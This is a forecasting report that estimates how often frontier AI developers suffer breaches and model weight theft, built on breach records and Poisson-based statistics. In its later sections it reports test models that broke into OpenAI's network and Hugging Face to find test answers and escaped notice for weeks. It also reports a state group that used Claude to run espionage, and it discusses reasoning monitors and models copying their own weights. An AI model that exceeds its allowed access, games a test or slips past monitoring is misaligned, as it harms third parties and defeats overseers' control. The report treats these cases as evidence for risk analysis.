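Neuberger said that any files or emails on a compromised network had probably been exposed. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that the attackers also obtained proprietary tools that FireEye used to find weaknesses in its customers' defences. A security firm has good reason to guard such tools more closely than ordinary code, so this case resembles the theft of a protected asset more than most thefts in the firm count do.

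At SolarWinds itself, the intruders read staff email and moved files that the company believed held source code, though it could not determine what was in them. The intruders had access by January 2019, at least nine months before they first tested their tampering in October 2019 and almost two years before FireEye's discovery.

### Why denominators are rare

Only the attacker is sure to know every target. A company that blocks an intrusion often can't tell who was behind it, let alone which other companies the same group tried. Investigators spend their time on organisations that need help, so their reports mostly cover victims. Governments may know little more. Neuberger said that US intelligence agencies have almost no view into private networks, and that legal barriers and disincentives keep companies from sharing information with the government.

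The exceptions come from companies whose products let them watch one attacker work against many targets. Microsoft can see attacks on customers of its email and cloud services, and Anthropic can see what attackers ask its model Claude to do.

### Microsoft's count of Russian attacks

In October 2021, Microsoft (2021) reported a new campaign by the group behind SolarWinds. Since May, the group had targeted more than 140 technology resellers and service providers, which often have access to their customers' systems. Microsoft believed the group had compromised as many as 14 of them, or about 10%. The group, which Microsoft then called Nobelium and now calls Midnight Blizzard, later broke into Microsoft's own email.

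This 10% is the best-documented success rate for a state campaign against technology companies, but it is provisional because Microsoft caught the campaign early and was still investigating. Many resellers are presumably easier to breach than Google or OpenAI, which would make 10% too high for a frontier developer. However, the group used well-known techniques and exploited no software flaws, so this may not have been its best effort.

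Microsoft also gave a count of individual attacks. Between 1 July and 19 October 2021 it told 609 customers that the group had attacked them 22,868 times in total, with a success rate "in the low single digits". It did not specify whether that was a percentage of attacks or of customers. Take 2% as an example. If 2% of customers suffered a breach, there were about 12 victims. If 2% of attacks succeeded, the picture is much worse, because each customer faced about 38 attacks on average. With independent attacks, the chance of at least one success against such a customer would be:

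1 − 0.98^38 ≈ 54%

Real attacks are far from independent, since a defence that stops one guessed password will usually stop the next. The example shows why the number of attempts, a, and the fraction that succeed, f, need the same unit. A forecaster who counts thousands of password guesses as attempts cannot multiply that count by a success fraction for whole campaigns against one company.

The number of attempts also changes sharply from year to year. In the three years before July 2021, Microsoft notified customers of 20,500 attacks by all state groups combined. This one group exceeded that total in less than four months.

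### The AI-assisted campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

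Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four, which gives a success rate of about 13%. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 5% to 30%. At one technology company, the group had Claude search internal databases and identify proprietary information. Elsewhere the group took login credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. The US government was not among the victims.

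The true fraction may be higher than 13%. Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them over ten days, which interrupted attacks that might have succeeded later. It could see only the work done with Claude, so it would have missed any breach that the group completed with other tools. However, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so a count based on the attackers' own records would have been too high.

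AI models have improved a great deal since then, and more attackers use them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and two of them have partial target counts:

- A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic's evidence links to Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly governments, diplomatic missions and defence companies. It took email from at least eight. If all eight were among the 20, the fraction is about 40%, but both numbers are minimums.
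- A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic described three breaches, or 6%, without giving a total. It did not attribute the group to a state, and two of its operators were undergraduates.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so a campaign that failed everywhere would be less likely to appear. That bias pushes the fractions up, so 40% should carry little weight in an estimate for a well-defended technology firm. A reasonable starting value for f is 10% per campaign, with a wide range around it.

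The firm count provides a check on that value. Since 2020, the eight large firms have had about 18 publicly confirmed intrusions into code or email per 100 firm-years. If one campaign in ten succeeded, and every success reached code or email and became public, each firm would face only about two campaigns a year. That seems too few for companies such as Microsoft and Google, given RAND's estimate that each top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Either the largest firms repel well over nine campaigns in ten, or many successful intrusions never become public. Both are probably true; the first would lower an estimate for weight theft, and the second would raise it.

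### Datasets of state cyber operations

Public datasets of state cyber operations are much larger than any list of famous campaigns. Three of the best known are the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data (DCID), the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) and the Council on Foreign Relations' Cyber Operations Tracker. They are useful for comparing states and following trends, but they do not supply the missing denominators.

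DCID, compiled by a team led by the political scientists Ryan Maness and Brandon Valeriano, covers operations between pairs of rival states since 2000. It records who attacked whom, the dates, the type of target, the severity and the objective, such as espionage or disruption. It records separately whether the attacker achieved that objective and whether the target state made a political concession, so an espionage operation can count as a success without changing any government's behaviour. But most espionage becomes public because somebody found evidence of an intrusion, so failures are scarce in the data and the recorded success rate is too high to use for f. The unit is also different, since a campaign against 30 companies in one country can be a single entry.

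EuRepoC, compiled by a group of European research institutes, includes incidents with a political dimension. Its coders separate data theft from disruption, and intruders who only gained control of a system from those who went on to misuse it. The second distinction is close to the one between "access" and the deeper levels in the firm count. An incident generally qualifies only if the attacker compromised a system or its data, so EuRepoC leaves out blocked attempts.

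The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists publicly known cyber operations since 2005 that it believes states sponsored. For each one, it records the suspected sponsor, the victims and the type of operation, but not whether the operation succeeded.

None of the three datasets has a category that matches large technology firms, so these firms' share of entries depends on how a forecaster reclassifies the victims. The Council's tracker groups software companies with banks in its private sector category. DCID lists information technology as one of several infrastructure sectors, and EuRepoC has a category for digital providers, but both labels can cover a small hosting company as well as Microsoft. Any percentage based on these labels alone would describe a much broader group than the potential victims of weight theft.

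### Broad campaigns and operations aimed at one asset

Some attackers collect whatever they can find. McAfee's 2011 paper *Revealed* described a long-running operation, which McAfee named Shady RAT, that stole data including source code, email archives, legal contracts, design drawings and plans for oil and gas auctions. McAfee estimated the total at petabytes and could not tell what was happening to most of it. In March 2025, the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals and described a "reckless and indiscriminate" hacker-for-hire industry that served Chinese police and intelligence agencies.

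If a company is hard to enter, such attackers can move on to an easier one and still count the campaign as a success.

Other operations need one particular thing, such as the signing key that Storm-0558 used against Microsoft. The SVR needed control over how SolarWinds built its software, and spent months inside the company before testing that control. The reported search for Google's surveillance database would also belong in this group.

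Weight theft is closer to these targeted operations because the thief wants specific files, and only a few companies hold the most capable models. Stealing a developer's email or source code may help, but it does not achieve the goal. The success rates of broad campaigns are therefore weak evidence about w, the chance that an intruder with a foothold copies the weights.

They can also mislead about f over a longer period. An attacker with no good substitute for a target has reason to keep trying. If each campaign has an independent 10% chance of gaining a foothold, five campaigns against the same developer have a 41% chance of at least one success, and ten have a 65% chance. These odds would be lower if the developer learned from each attempt, and higher if the attacker learned faster than the developer.

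Whether an intrusion campaign counts as a success depends on the goal used to score it, as a criminal case in Anthropic's 2026 report shows. A Russian-speaking actor stole access keys for several companies' AI models from an AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The actor tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed, and the actor never breached Anthropic's own systems. The operation had some success as a search for anything valuable, but none in getting access to the unreleased model.

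Broad and aimed operations can also be stages of the same effort. Neuberger called the SolarWinds operation "broad and indiscriminate", whereas SolarWinds thought it highly targeted. Both descriptions fit, because the malicious update reached thousands of organisations and the attackers then pursued a few of them. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams after collecting what it wanted. A broad campaign with no plan to steal weights could likewise breach a frontier developer, and a team that wants the weights could then take over that access. Forecasters should therefore include broad campaigns when they estimate how often attackers get in, and use aimed operations to estimate how often attackers who get in reach the weights.

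## Security incidents at AI developers

Only companies that build or host AI models have weights to lose, so incidents at those companies form the narrowest reference class. *The International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI risks written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By 5 December 2026, no frontier developer had announced a weight theft, and no established news outlet appears to have reported a confirmed one.

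The finding excludes unconfirmed accusations, thefts known only to the victim or an intelligence service, undetected thefts, and leaks by approved recipients, so it does not establish that nobody has stolen weights.

With no thefts to count, forecasters can look at how close other incidents came. The incidents below fall into four groups, from furthest to closest:

- **Use only:** someone ran a non-public model without permission, but its weights stayed where they were.
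- **Internal material:** someone obtained a developer's code, designs, staff messages or login secrets.
- **Research systems:** someone gained administrator-level control over machines that the developer uses to train or test models.
- **Weights:** someone copied non-public weights to a place outside the developer's control.

### The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the online forum 4chan for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then too many people had the weights for this to contain the leak.

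The largest of the models had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Today's frontier models take up terabytes, which makes them harder to share, but anyone with a fast connection and a few large drives could still do it.

This leak is the only known case in which non-public weights escaped from one of the four developers counted below. It is evidence about the risks of sharing weights rather than about Meta's defences against intruders. Nevo's arithmetic for 50 employees applies equally to outside recipients, so the risk grows quickly as more of them receive the weights.

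Meta had less to lose from the 2023 leak of its first Llama model's weights than most developers would today, and it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July. A company whose income depends on keeping its weights private would share them with far fewer people and watch those people more closely, so the leak should count for little in a forecast about OpenAI or Anthropic.

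### The Google engineer who took trade secrets

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The documents described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. While still working at Google, Ding had dealings with two Chinese technology companies, one of which Ding had founded.

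The charges against Ding did not involve model weights, so the case belongs under internal material. It is still relevant to forecasting weight theft. It is the only incident at a frontier developer in which a court has found that trade secrets were stolen to benefit a foreign government, which US law calls economic espionage. It also involved no break-in, because Ding already had access.

Google discovered the copying only around the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after it began. An employee stealing weights might be caught sooner, because weights are much larger than documents. To copy one terabyte over the same 11 months, Ding would have had to move about 3 gigabytes every day. Some engineers move that much data in their normal work, but a company that watches its weights closely is much more likely to notice a transfer of that size than the copying of a few pages of text.

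### Break-ins by outsiders

In early 2023, an intruder broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products and technologies. The New York Times revealed the break-in, the earliest known at a frontier developer, in July 2024. The intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology, but apparently no training data, algorithms, results or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The Times reported that the intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

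Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which tier of attacker this was. According to The Blaze's summary of the Times report, the company told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI, and assumed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If so, one person got into the internal discussions of the company that had just released ChatGPT, but the incident could also be a state intrusion that has been misclassified. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, has said that its security was too weak to keep out foreign actors who wanted its secrets. He was in dispute with the company by then, but had also seen its defences as an employee.

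Attackers reached OpenAI again in May 2026 by tampering with TanStack, a widely used open-source library for building web applications. The attack affected two employee devices, and the attackers took a limited number of login credentials from code repositories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that they had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

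The attackers gained a foothold at OpenAI but may not have chosen it as a target. Anyone who tampers with a popular library gains access to whichever companies install it. The attack on GitHub that month worked in a similar way, through a tampered add-on on an employee's device. Supplier attacks therefore raise the number of footholds at frontier developers, but they are weak evidence of how often intruders go on to copy weights, because the first intruders may have no interest in them. They also make breaches at different developers more likely to coincide, since the companies use much of the same open-source software.

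Intruders gained access to source code at two AI developers later in 2026. Researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's private code in September, and Meta disclosed in October that code for some of its products had been stolen. Neither company has reported losing any model weights.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The newsletter AI Engineering Weekly Digest (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that unauthorised users gained access to it that month. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

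The reports describe only people using the model, and Anthropic could cut off their access. Those users could still have used the model for harmful purposes or collected its answers for distillation. The newsletter wrote of a restricted tool "leaking outside controlled deployment", which a reader could easily take to mean that the weights had leaked.

The case shows that the wording of forecasting questions matters. A question on whether anyone would "gain unauthorised access to Mythos" would probably have resolved yes within weeks of the model's announcement, while one about copied weights would still be open. The case also shows that a developer's partners can be the weak point in its security. If the supplier had held the weights on its own machines, a similar lapse could have ended in theft.

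### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of OpenAI's own network and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. A week later it added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The models were looking for answers to a test of their hacking abilities, and no person had directed them to attack either company.

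The table combines the companies' own summaries with figures from OpenAI's technical report, as given in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Company | What the models reached | What the company said they did not affect |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one; four private code repositories; login secrets; five customer datasets | Any other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages |
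| OpenAI | 956 stored secrets; administrator access to a research cluster and to part of its cloud infrastructure | Customer data; the working and availability of its products |

Hugging Face later said that the five datasets appeared to contain material related to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The only customer records the models read were technical data about search queries. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on four other services.

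Neither company has reported that the models reached or copied non-public weights. The statement about Hugging Face's customer-facing models offers some reassurance, but it does not separately mention the private models that customers can also keep on the platform. In its accounts, OpenAI rules out effects on customer data and products but does not say whether any of the 956 secrets could have been used to reach stored weights.

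OpenAI tightened its control over weights after the incident. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it. In late August, OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had quarantined the prototype's weights and was further restricting access to model weights in general. These steps would make sense even if no weights had been exposed, because the prototype itself had caused most of the damage.

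The known damage grew during the investigations, as it had after the Russian intrusion into Microsoft. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several login secrets, and said the company was still checking whether customer data was affected. The counts of servers and repositories came out in August.

This is the deepest publicly known intrusion at a frontier developer, but it is hard to use in a forecast. OpenAI had put the models to work inside its own network, so their success there does not help estimate how often outside attackers get in. Their entry into Hugging Face counts as a successful outside attack, but Hugging Face is a model host, not a frontier developer.

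The incident is more useful as evidence of what can happen after entry. An OpenAI team noticed some of the models' forbidden activity in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The alert that led to a full investigation came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sign. By then the models had administrator access to a research cluster. A human intruder who left equally faint signs might have had just as long to look for weights.

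OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. It said the wider monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This lowers the risk from the company's own models but does much less against human intruders, who leave no written reasoning.

The incident also complicates the definition of weight theft. If a model copied its own non-public weights to an outside server without permission, that would count as theft, but it would not resolve a forecasting question about operations directed by the Chinese government. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also found their models hacking real systems during tests, so a forecaster who wants the total risk to a developer's weights should include this route, even though the older breach records of technology firms contain no similar cases.

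### How close each incident came

To calculate a rate from these cases, a forecaster again has to choose companies by a rule that does not depend on whether they were breached. This count covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which were all training leading language models at the start of 2023 and have continued since. It runs from 2023 to 2026 and treats 2026 as a full year, which gives 16 developer-years. It excludes Hugging Face because that company mainly hosts other people's models.

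The rules for including incidents at AI developers are looser than those for the eight large firms. They cover incidents involving employees, recipients of weights or a developer's own models, and they accept well-sourced press reports, because any of these can show how weights might escape. They still exclude supplier breaches that exposed only customers' details, such as the November 2025 breach at Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier.

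| When it happened | Developer | Who did it | What they reached | Closest point to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | An employee | Designs for AI chips and data-centre software | Internal material |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Unidentified | Staff discussions of its technology | Internal material |
| March 2023 | Meta | Probably an approved recipient | LLaMA weights | Weights, through a leak |
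| April 2026 | Anthropic | Unidentified users | Claude Mythos Preview, through a supplier | Use only |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Attackers who tampered with TanStack | Two staff devices, some login secrets | Internal material |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Its own models | 956 secrets, a research cluster | Research systems |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Security researchers | Private code | Internal material |
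| 2026, disclosed in October | Meta | Unidentified | Source code, some staff data | Internal material |

Counting each incident at the closest point it reached, and at every point further out, gives these rates:

| Closest point reached | Incidents | Per 100 developer-years |
|---|---|---|
| Use only, or closer | 8 | 50 |
| Internal material, or closer | 7 | 44 |
| Research systems, or closer | 2 | 13 |
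| Weights, including leaks | 1 | 6 |
| Weight theft | 0 | 0 |

The top rows mix very different events, so they should not be used directly in the formula. For an outside attacker, four cases are relevant because outsiders broke into a developer's own systems or code: the OpenAI forum, TanStack, Hacktron AI and the theft of Meta's code. This gives a rate of 25 per 100 developer-years. A stricter count would exclude the forum breach, which OpenAI had not confirmed when the press reported it, and the Hacktron AI case, in which Hacktron AI's staff were testing security. That would leave two cases, or 12.5 per 100 developer-years.

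The eight large technology firms have had about 18 confirmed intrusions into code or email per 100 firm-years since 2020, a rate between those two figures. On this evidence, outsiders break into frontier developers about as often as into other large technology firms. However, the two records overlap, because Google and Meta supply half of the developer-years and the theft of Meta's code appears in both counts. A forecaster who treats the records as independent will therefore be too confident.

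OpenAI accounts for four of the eight incidents and Anthropic for one, and no one has reported that the Anthropic incident reached the company's own systems. The gap could reflect better security at Anthropic, luck, the attention OpenAI attracts, or differences in what the two companies detect and disclose. Four years of history per company is too little to distinguish between these explanations.

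Five of the eight incidents happened or came to light in 2026, more than one per developer. Part of the increase comes from new causes, such as models that attack systems during tests, and part may come from closer press attention. Even so, someone forecasting 2027 should expect more incidents than the four-year average.

The zero in the last row is harder to use, because sixteen developer-years is too short a record to show that the yearly risk of weight theft is low, and an undetected theft would not appear in it. Also, very few of the incidents are known to have involved an attempt to take weights. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, OpenAI's models tried to get the answers to a test, and Hacktron AI was looking for security flaws. The Russian-speaking actor who attacked about thirty AI companies did target an unreleased Claude model, but sought only access to it and never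 got into Anthropic's systems. No public case shows what happens when a capable intruder inside a frontier developer's network looks for the weights.

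## Turning counts of breaches into a yearly probability

The eight large technology firms have had enough break-ins for a forecaster to estimate how often such firms are broken into. Nobody has confirmed a weight theft at a frontier developer, so the same calculation puts the rate of weight theft at zero, which is hard to believe. Statisticians have several ways of estimating a rate from a count of zero, and the estimates differ by a factor of two or more.

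### From a count to a probability

Suppose a firm suffers breaches at a constant rate of h a year. Cut the year into n short slices, each with an independent chance h/n of a breach. The chance of a year without a breach is (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches exp(−h) as the slices get shorter. The same reasoning gives the chance of exactly k breaches in T firm-years:

P(k) = (hT)^k × exp(−hT) / k!

The probability P(k) of k breaches in T years follows a Poisson distribution, where h is the yearly breach rate. A forecaster knows k and T and wants to estimate h. The derivative of log P(k) with respect to h is k/h − T, which is zero at h = k/T, so k/T is the rate that makes the observed count most probable. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach over the next t years is 1 − exp(−t × k/T).

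The table applies this to the three depths of intrusion over all 136 firm-years. The last row uses only the 56 firm-years since 2020.

| Depth reached | Intrusions | Rate per 100 firm-years | 95% range for the rate | Chance in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access or deeper | 16 | 11.8 | 6.7 to 19.1 | 11% | 44% |
| Code or email, or deeper | 12 | 8.8 | 4.6 to 15.4 | 8% | 36% |
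| Protected asset | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.1 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Code or email, or deeper, since 2020 | 10 | 17.9 | 8.6 to 32.8 | 16% | 59% |

The 95% range excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low. The top of the range is about three times the bottom for code or email, but more than 200 times for protected assets, because a single loss in 136 firm-years is compatible with both one loss every 25 firm-years and one every 5,000.

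The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges. The Poisson model assumes that all firms share one rate, that the rate stays constant over time, and that one breach does not make another more likely. The eight firms' record casts doubt on all three assumptions, because Microsoft dominates it, most cases are recent, and some were part of the same campaign.

### When the count is zero

As an illustration, five developers observed for four years without a theft give a record of 20 developer-years, 16 of them from the four developers counted earlier. If we ignore hidden thefts for now, the estimate k/T is zero. But this record would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 3% a year per developer, because the chance of no theft in 20 developer-years would be exp(−0.6), or 55%.

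Physicists face the same problem when a detector records no events. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods. These start with a prior, a distribution that describes what the forecaster believes about the rate before seeing the data, and update it with the observed count.

Classical statistics can still put an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is h, the chance of no theft in T developer-years is exp(−hT). That chance falls to 5% when hT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. At any rate above 3/T, a record with no thefts would therefore have had less than about a 5% chance of occurring. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 20 developer-years, it gives an upper bound of 15% a year.

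The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators use the rule when a side effect did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. A forecaster who reported 15% as the yearly risk of weight theft would make the same mistake.

Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate by treating each year as a trial with an unknown chance of a theft and assuming at the start that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n trials without a theft, the probability that the next trial also has none is (n + 1)/(n + 2). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) gives this formula for any unbroken run of observations. With n = 20, the estimated chance of a theft at a given developer next year is 1/22, or 4.5%.

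However, the problem does not define a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a decade and want the chance of one in the next. Counting the decade as a single trial gives 1/3, while counting it as ten yearly trials gives 10/21, or 48%. Forecasts for a group of developers have the same defect. If a trial is one year of all five developers, the record has four trials and the chance of at least one theft next year is 1/6, or 17%. If a trial is one developer-year, the chance is 5/26, or 19%.

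Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to let the trials shrink towards zero length. With no events during T, the chance of at least one during a further t becomes:

P = 1 − 1/(1 + t/T)

With T = 20 and t = 5, this gives 20%, and changing the unit of time no longer changes the answer.

### The gamma prior and Jeffreys' choice

The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a Poisson rate. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/β. After k events in T developer-years, the updated distribution (the posterior) is also a gamma, with parameters α + k and β + T. The prior therefore works like an earlier record of α events in β developer-years, added to the real one.

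Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. If no thefts have been observed, this prior gives the formula that Sevilla and Erdil recommend, and the 95% upper bound on the rate matches the rule of three.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting point. For a Poisson rate, Jeffreys' prior is flat in the square root of the rate, because the random scatter in the square root of a count is roughly the same whatever the true rate is. This corresponds to α = 0.5 and β = 0. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, describes it as equivalent to "half an event in no time". The posterior mean is:

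(k + 0.5)/T

For the 20 developer-years, the posterior mean is 2.5% a year, the median is 1.1%, and the 95% upper bound is 9.6%. The mean is more than twice the median because rates far above the median have some posterior probability.

To forecast for a group, the forecaster averages the Poisson probability over all the rates that remain plausible. For a gamma prior, the chance of at least one event during a further t developer-years is:

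P = 1 − ((β + T)/(β + T + t))^(α + k)

For five developers over one year, t = 5. With β = 0 and no recorded thefts, the expression reduces to 1 − 0.8^α, where 0.8 comes from the record and α comes entirely from the prior.

| Starting point | Mean rate for one developer | 95% upper bound | Chance that at least one of five is hit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior (α = 0.5) | 2.5% | 9.6% | 11% |
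| Flat prior (α = 1) | 5% | 15% | 20% |

Two forecasters with the same evidence can therefore differ by a factor of almost two without either making an error. As long as the count stays at zero, more years of data would lower both estimates, but the flat prior's mean rate would remain twice as high as Jeffreys'.

Even a few events would make the estimate much less sensitive to the choice of prior, a general point made in Atwood's *Zero failure data* (2014). For example, outsiders broke into the four developers' own systems or code four times in 16 developer-years. The raw rate is 25 break-ins per 100 developer-years, and the estimate is 28 with Jeffreys' prior and 31 with the flat prior.

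### Why breaches cluster

Breaches come in groups because firms share attackers, suppliers and software, which is why the large firms' 16 intrusions came from only 11 campaigns. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) adapts a standard epidemic model to cyber incidents, so that an infection at one firm raises the risk at others.

Statisticians often describe such data with the negative binomial distribution. Suppose the rate is low in most years and high when a large campaign is under way. If the rate varies according to a gamma distribution, the yearly counts follow a negative binomial, with mean μ and:

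variance = μ + μ²/θ

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so the term μ²/θ measures the extra variation, which statisticians call over-dispersion. A small θ means strong clustering. The chance of a year with no events is (1 + μ/θ)^(−θ), which is higher than the Poisson value of exp(−μ). Engineers use the same link between the two distributions for equipment failures. *Fitting of failure rate data to gamma Poisson distribution* applies it to nuclear plant data with many zeros.

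The intrusions at large firms are mildly over-dispersed, meaning that the yearly counts vary somewhat more than a Poisson model predicts. Grouped by the year they became public, the 16 cases average 0.94 a year with a variance of 1.31, which is 1.4 times the mean. A Poisson model with that mean predicts no new cases in 39% of years, and a negative binomial model with the same mean and variance predicts 45%. In fact, 8 of the 17 years, or 47%, had no new cases. Seventeen years are too few to rule out chance, and part of the extra variation comes from the rise in cases since 2020.

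Clustering also changes what we can infer from a record without thefts. If a campaign would hit either all five developers or none, the 20 developer-years contain only four independent observations, one for each calendar year. Under Jeffreys' prior, the chance that at least one developer is hit next year is still 1 − (4/5)^0.5, or 11%. But each developer's risk is also 11%, compared with 2.4% if the thefts were independent.

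The real situation lies between these extremes. Developers share open-source libraries and cloud providers, but each has its own controls around its weights, so clustering should be stronger for footholds than for completed thefts. Clustering therefore matters more when forecasting whether a particular developer will be hit than when forecasting whether any developer will be.

### Breach-frequency studies

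Insurers need to know how often breaches happen and whether they happen together, so most of the statistical work comes from insurance research. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) combined two public databases into a set of 1,713 breaches at US organisations between January 2005 and September 2017, each exposing more than 10,000 personal records. They fitted a negative binomial distribution with a mean that grows over time to the half-yearly counts of breaches by outside hackers.

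| Records taken | Hacking breaches | Growth per year | θ | p-value against a Poisson model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 623 | 8% | 14.8 | 0.0003 |
| More than 100,000 | 242 | 11% | 11.9 | 0.05 |
| More than 1 million | 88 | 19% | 4.6 | 0.15 |
| More than 10 million | 41 | 17% | 3.2 | 0.47 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing at least this much over-dispersion if breach counts followed a Poisson distribution. The Poisson model clearly fails for the lowest threshold. The ratio of variance to mean rose from 2 to 3.5 over the period, as the counts grew.

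For breaches of more than a million records, the test no longer rejects the Poisson model. *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents* (2024) describes a similar earlier result, in which breach counts followed a negative binomial distribution overall but a Poisson distribution above 500,000 records. The largest breaches may still cluster, because the estimates of θ fall as breaches get larger, which suggests more clustering, but there are too few cases to establish it. There are no cases at all of weight theft, so the forecaster has to judge from how attackers operate whether thefts would cluster.

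The growth rates also depend on which types of breach are counted. When Wheatley and colleagues included every type, such as lost laptops and accidental disclosures, they found no significant growth in breaches exposing more than 50,000 records, although hacking did grow. The hacking trend is the better guide to theft by an outside attacker. However, personal records are a poor stand-in for model weights, and the data end in 2017.

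*Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2026) examines whether different industries suffer breaches at the same time. It sorts 772 weeks of US breach records into 20 combinations of sector and breach type, and marks which of them had an incident each week. On average 5.4 of the 20 did, with a range from 0 to 14. The busiest week is weak evidence of a common cause, because a Poisson distribution with the same mean would also be expected to produce about one week of 14 or more in a record that long. A single bad month for AI developers would likewise be weak evidence of a common cause.

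#### Company size and the choice of denominator

Large companies suffer more breaches. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) matched 735 breaches between 2006 and 2015 to 4,950 companies listed on US stock exchanges. Breach frequency rose with market value to the power of 0.6, so a company ten times as valuable had about four times as many breaches. The relationship held for market values between about $100 million and $100 billion, a range that excludes today's largest technology firms.

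Only 400 of the 4,950 companies had a breach, although nine of the ten largest did. If every company had faced the same Poisson rate, the 735 breaches would have hit about 680 different companies. The shortfall shows that breaches are over-dispersed between companies as well as between years.

The breach rate in these figures also depends on which companies are counted. Over ten calendar years, 735 breaches among 4,950 companies is a rate of 1.5 per 100 firm-years. Counting only the 400 companies that had a breach gives 18 per 100, about twelve times as high.

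The most recent large study, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), uses a denominator closer to the second kind. It draws on a commercial database of more than 150,000 security incidents and estimates that a typical firm's chance of at least one significant incident in a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. The figure for the information sector, which includes software and media companies, is 8.4%. However, the calculation covers only organisations already in the database, and Cyentia calls the result an upper bound.

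Cyentia's 9.3% is only coincidentally close to the 8% yearly chance of a confirmed code or email intrusion at the eight large firms. Cyentia's incidents include ransomware, fraud and accidental disclosure, and its typical firm is far smaller than Apple or Google. Firms with more than $100 billion in revenue had 3.46 times the median probability, which would put them at roughly 30% a year. An earlier Cyentia analysis, which Claims Journal (2020) reported, put the yearly chance of a data breach at about one half for the 250 US companies with the highest revenue. The 2025 study found that the risk for the very largest firms had fallen since 2008, but it gives the fall as 50% in one passage and a third in another.

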